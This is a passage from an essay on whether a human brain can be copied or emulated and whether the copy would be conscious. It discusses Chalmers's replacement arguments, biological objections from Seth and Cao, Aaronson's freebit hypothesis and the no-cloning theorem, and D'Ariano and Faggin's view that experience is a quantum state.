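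A system can tolerate noise without being classical. A quantum computer with error correction tolerates a good deal of noise, yet nobody can copy the unknown quantum state it protects. Functionalists can reasonably reply that error correction takes elaborate machinery and that nobody has found any in neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom rated it "very unlikely" that an emulation would need quantum computation. But that is a claim about brain physics, and the brain's tolerance of noise isn't enough to establish it.

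In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth questions whether brains have scale separation, meaning that their large-scale activity does not depend on small-scale details. Computers have it because their designers make sure that software does not depend on the details of the hardware. Brains may not, because evolution keeps whatever works, including accidental dependencies between large and small scales. *Is the mind a program?* raises a similar challenge. The pattern of spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send, is a natural candidate for the brain's software, but it qualifies only if nothing below that level changes which spikes come next. Seth points out that researchers have recently developed ways to measure this by testing whether knowing the fine details improves predictions at the coarse level, beyond what the coarse level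 itself allows.

To get from a brain that survives disturbance to a machine with no living parts, functionalists need another argument.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The philosopher Ned Block argued against functionalism by imagining the population of China organised so that each person plays the part of a neuron. He thought it bizarre that the crowd as a whole would have a mind. The philosopher John Searle made the same point with water pipes. Chalmers answers that it seems just as odd that 100 billion neurons should produce a mind, and yet they do. He concludes that such intuitions lead to a stand-off, which he tries to break with a thought experiment about gradual change.

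In 1980 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn suggested that if engineers replaced your brain cells with chips that had the same inputs and outputs, you would probably just go on talking. The roboticist Hans Moravec later imagined a robot surgeon that replaces an awake patient's brain with a simulation, layer by layer, while the patient presses a button to compare the simulation with the tissue.

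In Chalmers's version, a man is at a basketball game, enjoying the bright red and yellow uniforms and suffering from a headache. Engineers replace one of his neurons with a chip. Tiny devices on the chip convert incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, and convert the results back. Then they replace a neighbouring neuron, and because the two chips can now communicate digitally, they remove the converters between them. They go on until only chips are left. The argument runs as follows:

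1. Suppose that a silicon machine could have the same detailed functional organisation as a conscious person and yet have no experience.
2. There is then a series of systems that leads from the person to the machine, in which each system differs only slightly from the one before and all of them have the same functional organisation.
3. Somewhere along the series, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade away.
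4. If it vanished suddenly, the replacement of a single neuron, or even of a few molecules within it, would abolish a whole field of rich experience. No known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like this.
5. If it faded, some system in the middle would be conscious, rational and attentive, but wrong about nearly everything it was experiencing. It would praise the bright red uniforms while it saw a tepid pink, and complain of a throbbing headache while it felt a twinge.
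6. It is much more plausible that rational, attentive beings are generally right about their own experience.
7. So the supposition in step 1 is probably false, and the silicon machine has experiences too.

Opponents often attack a simpler argument than Chalmers's. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents the replacement story as an induction in which one replacement makes no difference, so neither does the next, and so on to the last. That would be a bad argument. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but it doesn't follow that a single grain is a heap. Chalmers accepts that consciousness might come in degrees, and bases his argument on how strange the intermediate systems would be.

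### The dancing qualia argument

The argument so far is meant to show that the silicon machine would have experiences, but those experiences might differ from the person's. Perhaps the machine sees blue where the person sees red and has always called it "red". The systems in the middle would then still see distinctions where they report them, so they would not be badly wrong about anything, and premise 5 would not apply.

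Chalmers therefore adds a second story. Suppose the person sees red, the silicon machine sees blue, and each step in the series between them replaces one tenth of the brain. Ten differences too small to notice could not add up to the difference between red and blue, so at least one step must make a noticeable difference. The engineers install the silicon circuit from that step in the person's head as a backup, beside the neural circuit that does the same job. A switch connects one or the other to the rest of the brain.

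When someone flips the switch, the apple on the desk should turn from red to blue in the person's experience, or at least to a noticeably different colour, and back again when they flip it back. His qualia, the felt qualities of experience, would "dance". But he would not notice the change, start, exclaim or even lose his train of thought, because both circuits send the same signals to the rest of his brain. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that someone could pay full attention to such a change and miss it.

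Chalmers limits each step to a tenth of the brain because replacing half might create a new person, who could hardly be expected to notice a change. He says the argument can't rule out very slight differences between shades, or differences at the edge of attention. It also can't rule out that experience depends on a system's speed or its past, because a switch can't connect two circuits that run at very different speeds, or give one person two histories. He thinks each of these possibilities would make the laws of nature oddly arbitrary.

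He also says there would be little point in doing the experiment, because we already know that the person would report no change. He still thinks the report would be hard to dispute. This seems too generous to his own side, because the design of the circuits guarantees the report whether or not the colours dance, so it can't be evidence for either view. His argument depends entirely on the claim that an attentive person could not be that wrong about their own experience.

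### Could experience fade without anyone noticing?

Searle accepted that experience might fade, but not that the person would be unaware of it. In his version, the patient realises with horror that he is going blind and tries to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could be this horror. The remaining neurons do what they would have done if the man had seen normally and felt no horror, and Searle would hardly say that the chips are horrified. The reply is convincing unless beliefs can change without any change in how the brain works.

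Someone could instead accept that the person wouldn't know. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, does not find this absurd. He argues that introspection could well miss a real difference in experience if the signals that reach the front of the brain stay exactly the same. One of his readers defended Chalmers, who grants that this is logically possible and denies only that it happens in our world.

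Some patients deny that they are blind and seem badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers sets these cases aside because the patients' reasoning is impaired, while the man at the basketball game reasons as well as ever. Seth brings up change blindness, in which healthy people fail to notice large changes in a scene. Saad answers that people typically miss changes they are not attending to, whereas the man is looking straight at the uniforms. He adds that the fading argument compares different systems in a series, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change.

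Seth also follows Block in objecting that the argument begs the question, because if consciousness depends on the material, putting in the chips would affect it. But Chalmers doesn't assume there would be no effect. He works out what the effect would have to be and argues that it is hard to believe, which is a normal way to test a theory. According to Saad, Block has since changed his mind about this objection.

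Premise 6 is the weakest point. People's judgements about their experience are usually reliable, but the evidence for this comes from ordinary brains, in which changes in function accompany changes in experience. When someone gets drowsy, for example, their experience fades and so does their ability to describe it. Nobody has observed a case in which the material changes and the function stays the same, so the premise extends the pattern to a new kind of case.

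Still, giving up the premise would create a serious problem. If experience could fade without any effect on what a person believes, the woman would be equally sure that she sees red whether or not she did. In the same way, the sceptic's own certainty of being conscious would not depend on the experience it is supposed to be about. This doesn't prove that silicon can be conscious, but it makes the alternative much harder to accept than it looked in Block's and Searle's examples.

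### What if the behaviour changed?

The argument assumes that the person's behaviour and judgements stay the same throughout. Seth asks whether that is plausible if consciousness is disappearing. He cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who expects that replacing living parts with non-living ones would inevitably change both the system's internal workings and its behaviour. If the behaviour changes, there is no longer reason to insist that the experience stays the same.

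Chalmers answers by stipulating that each chip does exactly what the neuron it replaces did, but this narrows his conclusion. If no chip could do that, the silicon machine would not be a functional isomorph of the brain, and his principle would not apply to it. As Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the principle is even compatible with a world where the laws of nature allow only neurons, glia (the other main cells of the brain) and the like to have the right organisation.

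The team that wants to copy the woman therefore has to establish both that the same organisation brings the same experience, as Chalmers argues, and that silicon can have that organisation. Seth calls the idea that minds are not tied to carbon-based biology "substrate flexibility", and Saad criticises him for treating an argument for the first claim as an argument for substrate flexibility.

### What a silicon neuron would have to do

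In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), the philosopher Rosa Cao makes the most detailed case against the second claim. She accepts that function matters, but argues that neurons do such varied things that few materials could do them all. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that different physical systems share psychological properties, but Cao thinks neuroscience makes this look much less likely than it did in 1967.

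In the simple picture, a neuron adds up incoming signals and either fires or does not. Cao lists many things that this picture leaves out. A neuron changes its own internal state, and so its future responses, so a chip would have to copy those changes too. For some purposes the working unit may be a single branch of the neuron, which can release transmitter without involving the rest of the cell. Glia influence the signals at synapses. The molecule ATP, which supplies cells with energy, also carries messages between them.

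Nitric oxide is one of the hardest signals to reproduce in silicon because it passes straight through cell membranes and affects whatever is nearby, whereas most neurotransmitters act at or near the synapse that releases them. Seth, summarising Cao, says that a silicon replacement would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places. He also cites a 2023 study which found that some spikes help protect the neuron from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. A chip would not need this protection, but it would still have to send those spikes at the right moments because other neurons receive them. To do that, it would have to keep track of the chemistry that the replaced neuron would have had.

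Sandberg and Bostrom had considered many of these complications in 2008 and thought most of them manageable. Nitric oxide spreads up to about 0.1 or 0.2 millimetres from the cell that releases it, so quickly and widely that a model could track it on a fairly coarse grid. Glia might increase the storage needed at least tenfold, but they work much more slowly than neurons, so the amount of computation would grow by much less. Active neurons can also affect their neighbours directly through electric fields. Modelling these might require dividing the brain into 1.4 trillion small cubes and recording the field in each, which would take around ten terabytes, little enough to fit on one large hard drive today.

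They were estimating the cost of simulating a whole brain, whereas the replacement story puts chips inside a living one. A chip surrounded by real neurons has to sense and release real nitric oxide. In a complete simulation, the gas is more numbers in the same memory. So Cao's objection is more damaging to the intermediate stages of the thought experiment than to the machine the team switches on during the woman's breakfast. Chalmers thinks that practical obstacles at those stages, such as too little room for the chips, don't affect the principle. Seth disagrees, because he thinks it is hard to learn about our world by imagining things its laws may forbid.

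Simulation poses a difficulty for Chalmers's principle, which requires physical components that affect one another. In an ordinary computer, a limited number of processors take turns updating the stored states of a vast number of simulated neurons. Chalmers responds with another thought experiment that proceeds in small steps. A tiny person replaces each neuron and follows its rules. One of them then takes over a neighbour's job as well, using written notes to keep track of both, and this continues until a single person does everything from a huge pile of notes. Chalmers argues that if the causal organisation survives among the marks on paper, so does the experience, although it would not belong to the person doing the work.

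The philosopher Derek Shiller doubts that the organisation survives. As Seth reports, Shiller notes that a bucket of water might briefly match the organisation of a brain if you divided it into parts in the right way. To rule this out, functionalists have to restrict what counts as a part, for instance by requiring parts to play their roles through their own causal powers. Shiller argues that current artificial neural networks don't meet such requirements. If he is right, the team might need a machine with a separate physical unit for every neuron, and an ordinary computer running the same calculations would not be enough.

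Most who replied to Seth in 2025 and 2026 accept that brains are complicated and ask why the complications matter. In *Is biology necessary for consciousness?*, Reichert (2025) finds that Seth's case for consciousness being inherently biological is inconclusive, though he does not claim that computers are likely to be conscious. He argues that showing that biology differs from computers does not show that the difference matters for consciousness. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, adds that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, considers whether biology allows abilities that ordinary computers could never match in practice. He can't rule this out but calls it speculative, since fast digital machines already approximate continuous and parallel processes well.

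Seth replies to the point about approximation that a digital simulation of a continuous or chaotic process will generally not be exact. But the woman's brain never repeats itself exactly either, so an inexact copy could still stay within the range of what she might do. It matters more whether the simulation leaves out something systematic, such as the protective spikes, because that would bias the copy in a way that random noise does not.

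Experiments could help to settle this. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing very specific abilities under restricted conditions, where far fewer of the brain's functions matter. Her doubts are about reproducing a whole mind that can act in the wider world. Sandberg and Bostrom propose a test that comes closer to this case. If someone emulates the brain of a particular animal, people who know the animal should be able to recognise it from the emulation's behaviour. An emulated dog that greeted its owner and ignored strangers, as the real one did, would be good evidence that the emulation had kept the details that matter for behaviour. The conclusion that the emulated dog felt pleased to see its owner would still depend on Chalmers's argument.

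## The view that brains may hold quantum detail no one can copy

A team that agreed with Chalmers about everything would still have to decide how much detail to record about the woman's brain. In his 2013 essay, which is also the source of the climber and her unwanted backup, Aaronson explores the possibility that the record would have to include quantum details, which nobody can read without changing them. He is sceptical of the idea, and claims only that it is not obviously much crazier than its rivals and that evidence could refute it.

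He thinks the brain stores and processes information classically and is not a quantum computer. When he wrote, complicated entangled states generally lasted a few seconds at most in the coldest laboratories, and a brain is hot and wet. Quantum computers are good at tasks like factoring large numbers, which would have done little to help early humans survive on the African savannah. He also can't see what the hypothesis would explain, since a conscious quantum computer would be as mysterious as a conscious classical one. He thinks any quantum effects in the brain are small and short-lived, though they could still matter if the brain amplified them.

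### Why only a law of nature would do

Aaronson asks whether a machine could copy everything in a person's brain that affects her behaviour, without harming her, and from then on predict her as well as physicists predict a radioactive atom. Nobody can say when a single atom will decay, but physicists can calculate the odds. The machine would likewise have to give accurate odds for anything she might do, given what she sees and hears. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* describes a talk in which he called this the Prediction Game and asked whether a computer could ever convincingly win it.

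Many people would say that brains can't be copied because they are so complicated. Aaronson thinks this is a poor reason, because anyone can answer a practical difficulty by imagining better technology, such as nanorobots that swarm through the brain and record it. An online commenter argued that brains will stay unpredictable for countless ordinary reasons, and compared invoking the no-cloning theorem to hiring the world's best lawyer to fight a parking ticket. Aaronson replies that the lawyer may turn out to be necessary. An obstacle that will hold against every future technology has to come from the laws of physics.

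He finds no such obstacle in classical physics. Nobody can isolate a brain perfectly while copying it, or measure a position to infinitely many decimal places, but it would take a substantial argument to show that either fact sets a fundamental limit on copying. The classical version of the no-cloning theorem doesn't provide an obstacle either, because anyone can open Piponi's box and copy the coin as it lies. The team's opponents also can't rely on the amount of computing a brain does, since a predictor needs only slightly more computing power than the brain it predicts. That leaves quantum mechanics as the only known source of a permanent obstacle.

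This tells people where to look for a permanent obstacle but, as Aaronson makes clear, gives them no reason to think that one exists. He finds a world of copyable minds deeply puzzling, because a person who knew that a thousand exact copies of her existed would have no agreed way to decide which of them she should expect to be. But he says that such puzzles can't count as evidence that copying is impossible, because the universe has never tended to conform to human prejudices.

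### How much detail is enough?

The argument then depends on whether the brain has what Aaronson calls a "clean digital abstraction layer". A computer chip has one by design. A brain would have one if its large-scale features, such as the strengths of its synapses, held everything relevant to memory and thought, if a classical digital computation could model those features accurately, and if microscopic events affected them only as random noise with known odds.

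If the woman's brain has such a layer, the no-cloning theorem does not stop the team from copying it, in principle as often as they like. If it has none, any scan will either miss something that matters or measure quantum states and so disturb them. Aaronson allows that the smallest details that matter to thought may be many orders of magnitude larger than those a measurement would disturb. In that case, nanorobots could complete the scan without damaging her mind. He regards this as a question for neuroscience, and thinks nobody yet knows the answer.

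He thinks harmless measurements might be enough to build an imperfect copy, a "mockup", that would fool the woman's closest friends and relatives, possibly for decades. In a 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, he went further and said that we all but know that neurons and their fibres are the right level of description for cognition. He left open whether the apparent noise below that level might be connected to personal identity, and conceivably to consciousness and free will.

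That leaves two claims. The first is that the team's model would sometimes give the wrong odds for what the woman does, which experiments could in principle check. The second is that a copy without the quantum details would not have her identity, and it is hard to see what experiment could check that. Wrong odds would show that the copy was incomplete, but not that the missing part made her who she is.

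### Uncertainty without odds

Quantum randomness alone would not stop the team. If one of her neurons fires 30 per cent of the time in certain conditions, they can build a copy that does the same. Aaronson imagines a robot that uses the decay of radioactive atoms to generate random numbers. If the robot had free will, replacing the atoms with a program that imitated them would hardly take it away.

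He therefore needs a stronger kind of ignorance, which economists call Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in the 1920s. People have no agreed way to express this uncertainty as a probability. Almost everyone would give the same odds that the last digit of the Dow Jones index will be even three weeks from today, but they would not agree on the odds that humans will contact an alien civilisation within 500 years. Someone facing Knightian uncertainty might put the probability that a homeowner will default on a mortgage between 0.1 and 0.3, and refuse to be more precise.

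Some statisticians reply that a rational person always has a probability in mind, which others can discover from the bets she accepts. Aaronson answers that this assumes she must be willing to take one side of any bet. Even if she is, two rational people can start from different assumptions and never agree on the odds.

Unknown quantum states can produce this kind of uncertainty. Suppose a photon is heading for a pair of upright polarised sunglasses, and all anyone knows is that its polarisation lies within 45 degrees of vertical. The chance that it will pass is the square of the cosine of its angle from vertical, so it is between one half and one. If there is no good reason to favour any angle in that range, there is also none to favour any of those probabilities. Measuring the photon first would not help, because the measurement would change its state.

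A freebit is a qubit that would leave even the best-informed observer in this position. Aaronson imagines a superintelligent demon that can measure anything in the universe but has to obey the laws of physics. If the demon could reliably learn the qubit's state, the qubit is not a freebit. An ordinary bit cannot be a freebit, however mysterious its origin, because the demon could read it.

This is a demanding standard, as his example of a laser shows. Someone detects a beam of photons whose polarisations look random apart from a slight bias towards the vertical. The bias drifts over time, and nobody can fully explain why. Freebits might be responsible. Then it turns out that the photons come from a laser in the next room, and that the laser causes the drift, which is mostly predictable. Even if freebits had made the laser drift, that would not meet the standard, because the laser is a large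 classical object. The demon could have measured it without disturbing it and ignored whatever had happened to it before.

Aaronson calls the state of the laser a past macroscopic determinant of the photons. This means a large-scale fact that someone could have measured long before a quantum event, without disturbing the system, and used to calculate the event's odds. A freebit must have no such determinant anywhere in its history, back to the early universe.

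### Looking for a freebit

Most photons that reach the Earth come from the sun, which physicists understand well, so the sun plays the same role as the laser. Aaronson's best candidate is the cosmic microwave background, radiation that has crossed the universe since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang and causes a few per cent of the static on old television sets. Many of its photons probably reached us undisturbed.

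Aaronson raises two objections himself. Someone deep in a mine would be shielded from this radiation, and it would be odd if she lost her freedom until she came back up. The radiation also came from hot gas, which may have acted as one enormous laser. Andrew Foland, a reader, pressed this second point in the comments on Aaronson's blog post about the essay. He added that anything able to pass through the hot gas would hardly interact with a brain either. Aaronson replied that he distrusts arguments that something is hot and therefore holds no interesting information, because physicists once made that mistake about the radiation from black holes. He also conceded that closer study might rule the idea out.

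A typical photon of the background radiation also carries only about 10⁻²² joules, roughly a fortieth of the energy of random collisions between molecules at body temperature. Water absorbs such photons within a fraction of a millimetre, so nearly all of them would get no further than the woman's scalp.

Aaronson accepts that the background radiation can't be the full explanation. Settling the matter would require surveying every route by which a quantum state from the early universe could reach us, which he says is beyond him. He therefore answers the shielding objection by admitting that he has not found the carrier. Quantum mechanics permits freebits, but until someone finds the carrier, there is no evidence for them.

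### From a photon to a decision

Suppose that a suitable particle does get into the brain. Aaronson describes how it might affect a decision:

1. An electron in the brain absorbs a photon.
2. The paths of a few nearby molecules change slightly.
3. A sodium channel, one of the tiny pores that control whether a neuron fires, opens when it would otherwise have stayed shut.
4. The neuron fires and sets off others.
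5. The person makes a different choice, such as taking a job in a new city.

Neuroscientists model the opening of these channels as random, but they don't know where the randomness comes from. Christof Koch told the philosopher Mark Balaguer that it might come from amplified quantum events or from the ordinary jostling of molecules. Another neuroscientist, Haim Sompolinsky, doubts that such fluctuations have any role in thought, but agrees that nobody can yet rule out an effect of quantum chance on people's choices.

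The chain must be fast enough, because a photon's effect on a choice a year later would be too remote to matter. Ten seconds would be fine, and Aaronson thinks amplification plausibly takes about 30 seconds. The photon must also leave no other readable traces. If it changed something else that the team could measure harmlessly, they could learn about the photon from that and predict the woman's choice without touching her brain.

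These conditions are hard to meet together. The longer a disturbance takes to grow, the more time it has to spread to her pulse, her breathing or the air in the room. A fast chain avoids this, but only if the photon happens to reach a neuron that is already about to fire.

### The weather and the gerbil

Aaronson argues that amplified details could make people free without making the weather free, because the weather is unpredictable in an ordinary, probabilistic way. Suppose a supercomputer gives a 23 per cent chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain day next year. One extra butterfly might change whether the storm happens, but it would hardly change the 23 per cent, because the forecast already averages over millions of other butterflies. He thinks brains are different because they are balanced between order and chaos. Most changes to a few molecules would do nothing, but a change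 that pushed a critical neuron over its threshold could alter a whole pattern of firing, and perhaps the rest of a person's life.

Aaronson's answer is only half convincing. He is right that one neuron could matter more to a life than one butterfly does to a climate. But a neuron about to fire is sensitive to every passing molecule, and most of those molecules affect it with odds that physicists can calculate. A single freebit could change what the neuron does without much changing those odds, and Aaronson himself says that only the odds matter for the weather. His view would be stronger if much of the brain's noise came from freebits, but this seems unlikely because their origin is so special.

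Of the objections aimed specifically at freebits, he takes this one most seriously. In it, a computer program converses as well as any human and follows its code exactly, except that when it can't decide between two options, it breaks the tie using the movements of a gerbil in a box across the room. If the gerbil's movements depend on freebits, the program has both human-level intelligence and Knightian unpredictability, and it loses its freedom when someone disconnects the gerbil. That seems absurd, and it seems no less absurd to say that noise in the woman's neurons makes her free.

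Aaronson replies that the gerbil is separate from the program. Anyone could swap it for another gerbil or a random number generator without changing the program, so the gerbil is best seen as part of the program's surroundings. Nobody knows whether the noise in a brain can be replaced in the same way, because it arises in the same molecules that are involved in thinking. The reply fairly answers the charge of absurdity, but only if the brain has no clean abstraction layer.

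It also creates a difficulty for his own account of how freebits reach the brain. A photon that arrives from space is part of the woman's surroundings too, much like the gerbil. A reader who commented on the essay in 2013 asked what would stop the reception of freebits from being mere sensory input. If the photon arrives on Tuesday, the team can't predict what she will do next, but Monday's scan did not miss anything about her. The same would be true if a friend phoned her with surprising news. In his 2016 talk, however, Aaronson spoke of "microscopic yet essential details about each of us" that nobody could copy. Incoming photons do not supply such details, because for the theorem to limit copying and not just prediction, at least some of the details would have to be in her brain already when the team scans it, and stay there undisturbed until they mattered.

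Aaronson agrees that unpredictability, whatever its source, is not free will. He thinks it is a necessary condition for free will, and he studies it because scientists can make progress on it. In his view the brain itself makes the decisions, not a separate agent acting through freebits, and freebits are no more the essence of a person than the fatty coating on nerve fibres. He admits it sounds strange that an organised system could contain something impossible to predict that plays no part in explaining its organisation, but he sees no contradiction in it.

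### What would refute the view

The most direct refutation of this view would be a machine that predicted people as reliably as astronomers predict comets, or at least gave accurate odds for everything they did. Nothing so far comes close. Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict, four or more seconds ahead, which of two buttons a person would press, and were right about 60 per cent of the time. Aaronson once wrote a simple program that guessed whether a user would next type G or H from only the earlier keystrokes, and it was right about 70 per cent of the time. He does not think that this partial predictability threatens his view.

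Biologists could undermine the view by showing that microscopic events take far too long to affect a decision, or that they always leave other traces. Physicists could do so by showing that every quantum state that reaches a brain has a past macroscopic determinant, or that the early universe had a simple state that people could write down. Aaronson notes that in the last case, we might still be uncertain about where in the universe we are.

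Supporters could still defend the idea after some of these results by suggesting that freebits take a little longer to act. Aaronson compares this to supersymmetry, a theory whose predicted particles might always turn up at the next higher energy. He argues that both ideas can fail gradually, because freebits would explain less the longer they took to act.

A result that would confirm the view is much harder to imagine. If prediction machines kept failing, the reason might be freebits or just the ordinary difficulty of reading a brain. To confirm the view, someone would have to find the particles and trace their effects without measuring the states that are supposed to be unknowable.

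### The leftover original

Aaronson thinks the theorem would remove one of the oldest puzzles about copying people. In the story of the traveller to Venus, the staff have to decide what to do with the man still standing in the machine. If a person's identity depends on details that can't be copied, she could travel to Mars only by quantum teleportation. That always destroys the original, so nobody would be left on Earth.

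The solution depends on that condition and rules out only a perfect duplicate. By Aaronson's own account, the team might still build a mockup good enough to convince the woman's family while she is at home. His view implies that the mockup is not her, but a judge deciding which of them owned the house would need a way to tell them apart, and neither could produce her quantum state as evidence.

### Deleting a copy

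Some readers will suspect that this view is an excuse for treating machines badly. Aaronson calls that possibly the most pressing objection, and asks whether he would be willing to shoot a humanoid robot pleading for its life.

His answer is a general rule against the irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts, perspectives or ideas, except possibly by their owner. Destroying something is worse when it is more valuable, took longer to create or is harder to replace. The rule covers murder, the extinction of species and the burning of the Library of Alexandria. Under this rule, deleting the last copy of an emulated brain should count as murder, but if other copies exist, deletion is at worst like damage to property, because someone can restore the file. If nobody can back up a living brain, killing a human being always destroys the only copy.

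The rule's great advantage is that people could apply it without first settling whether emulations are conscious. For the same reason, it doesn't cover everything that might matter. If an emulation can suffer, hurting it is wrong however many backups exist. One reader of Aaronson's *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, a 2024 blog post, asked why shooting a copy would be acceptable when assaulting a person and then wiping her memory is not. A backup also contains nothing that happened after it was made. If the woman's silicon copy had lived for a year, restoring Tuesday's file would erase that year.

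The no-cloning theorem matters less here than it seems to, because protection under the rule depends on whether a backup exists. No one alive today has one, for ordinary engineering reasons. An emulation with no backup would have the same protection as a human being. The theorem would only guarantee that humans could never be backed up.

Another reader, Vanessa Kosoy, challenged the quantum part. In her story, a scientist kidnaps a baby, Alice, and replaces the unknown quantum states in her brain with states he has prepared and recorded. Alice grows up, becomes a computer scientist, marries and has three children, and nobody notices anything unusual. In principle, the scientist could make another Alice from his records. Kosoy asked whether this means that Alice is not conscious, and whether she would suddenly become conscious if an explosion destroyed the records.

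Aaronson's reply was about how people would treat copies. He imagined someone showing him a warehouse with a thousand identical copies of a person he loved, shooting a few and offering to print more. He granted that amplified quantum effects can't by themselves change a person's moral status. But if others can copy, restore and rewind someone, they can deal with her differently, and he thinks this could reasonably change what they owe her. This is a defensible view about replaceability, but it does not answer Kosoy's question about consciousness, because nothing in her story gives Alice a reason to feel different when the records burn.

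In the 2024 talk, which he gave while working on AI safety at OpenAI, Aaronson suggested training AI systems to value minds that nobody can copy or back up. He said that no one can prove or empirically refute the claim that unknown quantum states give such beings free will and sentience. In 2013 he had said that perhaps the most important point about his picture was that it could be refuted. The two statements are consistent only because experiments could show that people are predictable but could not show whether freebits make anyone sentient.

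Recent progress in AI doesn't count against his view, because he never argued that computers would fail at human tasks. In *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026), he writes that AIs now do better than most people on the majority of intellectual tasks where performance can be clearly judged. He also again rejects Penrose's claim that no program could capture human understanding.

The AI researcher Taylor Belrose goes much further, arguing in *AIs are not people* (2026) that software can never be conscious or have moral status because people can copy, reset and repeat it endlessly, whereas a living organism changes irreversibly. But if being copyable were enough to rule out consciousness, finding a clean abstraction layer in the woman's brain would show that she had never felt anything, even though she could reasonably treat the taste of her coffee as better evidence that she had.

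## The view that conscious experience is itself a quantum state

Aaronson asks whether quantum details in the brain influence what a person does, and leaves open whether they have anything to do with what she feels. Other writers hold that the feeling itself is a quantum state. If they are right, the no-cloning theorem applies directly to the woman's experience on Monday, even if that experience never affects her choices.

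The physicist Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano and Federico Faggin, the engineer who designed the first commercial microprocessor, have worked out the most detailed version of this view. Their *Hard Problem and Free Will* (2020) starts from Chalmers's question of why brain activity comes with any experience at all. They treat experience as a basic feature of information, much as physicists treat electric charge as a basic feature of matter, and don't try to derive it from something simpler. They also think that physics itself rests on information. This is a form of panpsychism, the view that experience exists throughout nature and not only in brains.

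### From private experience to quantum information

Their argument runs as follows:

1. Consciousness is a system's experience of its own information, including how that information changes.
2. Nobody can share an experience with anyone else, even in principle.
3. People can always share classical information, because they can read it without disturbing it.
4. So the information that a conscious system experiences is not classical.
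5. Quantum theory is the best-known theory of non-classical information, so D'Ariano and Faggin adopt it as the theory of experience.
6. A person has one definite experience at a time, not a range of possible experiences with odds attached. So an experience is a pure quantum state.

A pure state, such as the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ of a single qubit, completely describes a system on its own. You would use a mixed state to describe a qubit that someone had set to 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, if you hadn't seen the result. D'Ariano and Faggin illustrate the difference with a coin under someone's hand, which is heads although an onlooker can say only that the odds are even. In their view, the woman's experience of her coffee is a pure state, like the coin, and the team's best description of it from outside is a mixed state, like the onlooker's odds.

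They argue that sharing information, copying it and reading it without disturbance are equivalent abilities. If a physicist could read a photon's polarisation without disturbing it, she could measure it vertically, then diagonally, then at any other angle, until she knew its complete state, and then prepare as many photons like it as she wanted. If she could copy the photon instead, she could measure the copies and leave the original undisturbed. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so nobody can read one without disturbing it.

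In their account, entanglement explains how simple feelings combine into complicated ones. They imagine a red arrow pointing up in superposition with a green arrow pointing down. If colour and direction were superposed separately, the mixture would also include red arrows pointing down and green ones pointing up. In the entangled state, neither colour nor direction has a state of its own, and they suggest that the result would be a completely new quality of experience. The example is only an illustration, since nobody knows which quantum states would correspond to which colours.

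They also use entanglement to say where one mind ends and another begins. Two entangled systems have a pure state only as a pair, so on this view only the pair is conscious. This makes the theory vulnerable to decoherence, which entangles a system with its surroundings. The woman would have an experience of her own only while some system in her warm brain avoided decoherence.

### Does privacy need quantum physics?

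D'Ariano and Faggin call it a fact that people's experiences are not sharable, which is hard to dispute if it means that nobody shares them now. They acknowledge that the stronger claim, that nobody ever could, is a hypothesis. A neuroscientist who expects that scanners will one day reveal exactly what people feel can reject that hypothesis, and she will find no reason to change her mind in the rest of the argument.

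"Nobody can share her headache" is also ambiguous. It could mean that nobody can find out exactly what state she is in, or that nobody else can have that headache. The no-cloning theorem is relevant to the first meaning. But even in a purely classical world, a team with a complete record of every neuron in her head would not have her headache. This second kind of privacy needs no quantum physics, and it may be all that people notice when they say that their experience is private.

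Hartmut Neven of Google's quantum computing laboratory and his co-authors Read and Rees (2021) offer another explanation for why minds are private: people are different. *Do Robots powered by a Quantum Processor have the Freedom to swerve?* describes a thought experiment in which two identical systems can observe each other. When one smiles, the other can work out which state produces that smile, remember being in that state, and so know what its twin is feeling. A mother watching her child eat ice cream does something similar, but less exactly. The more two systems differ, the less each can know about the other's experience.

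Neven and his co-authors doubt that anyone could make two identical copies of a complex system or keep them in the same state. Quantum physics could be one reason, but it would hardly be the main one, because people already differ in so many classical ways, from their upbringing to the wiring of their brains.

The physicist Massimiliano Sassoli de Bianchi shares Faggin's doubt that the brain produces consciousness, but in *Uno sguardo sulla teoria quantistica della coscienza di Faggin-D'Ariano* (2025) he objects to using the no-cloning theorem to explain why experience is private, because the theorem doesn't prevent known states from being copied. If a physicist puts a qubit into a state of her choice, she has a complete quantum description of it, yet if the qubit has an experience, that experience should be as private as any other. He concludes that experiences are private because of what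 they are, not because of a limit on copying physical states. He also makes a much weaker argument, citing reports of telepathy and empathy to question whether this privacy is absolute, though he accepts that they don't automatically refute it.

He adds that a similar theorem covers mixed states, so privacy can't be the reason for tying consciousness to pure ones. The remaining reason is the claim that experience is definite, to which Sassoli de Bianchi replies that a mixed state does not always reflect someone's ignorance. Each half of an entangled pair is in a mixed state even for someone who knows everything about the pair, and he thinks this state is as real as any pure state. If so, parts of a larger conscious system might be conscious too.

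Experiments might support the view better than privacy does. D'Ariano and Faggin suggest looking for complementary experiences, which exclude each other as upright and diagonal measurements of a photon do. Their example is Magic Eye pictures, in which a hidden shape bulges out or sinks in depending on whether the viewer's eyes converge or diverge. But eyes can't do both at once, so a classical brain would also see only one shape at a time. A more convincing test would look for correlations between distant parts of the system that no classical theory can explain, as Aspect's group did with photons. For two points three centimetres apart, the measurements would have to take less than a tenth of a billionth of a second, or an ordinary signal could pass between them.

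### What the copy could remember

D'Ariano and Faggin argue that only a short-term buffer, which holds about a second of experience, is in a quantum state, and that long-term memory is classical. They infer that the buffer contains few qubits because, after looking at an unfamiliar scene for one second, a person can correctly answer only about a dozen more yes-or-no questions about it than by guessing.

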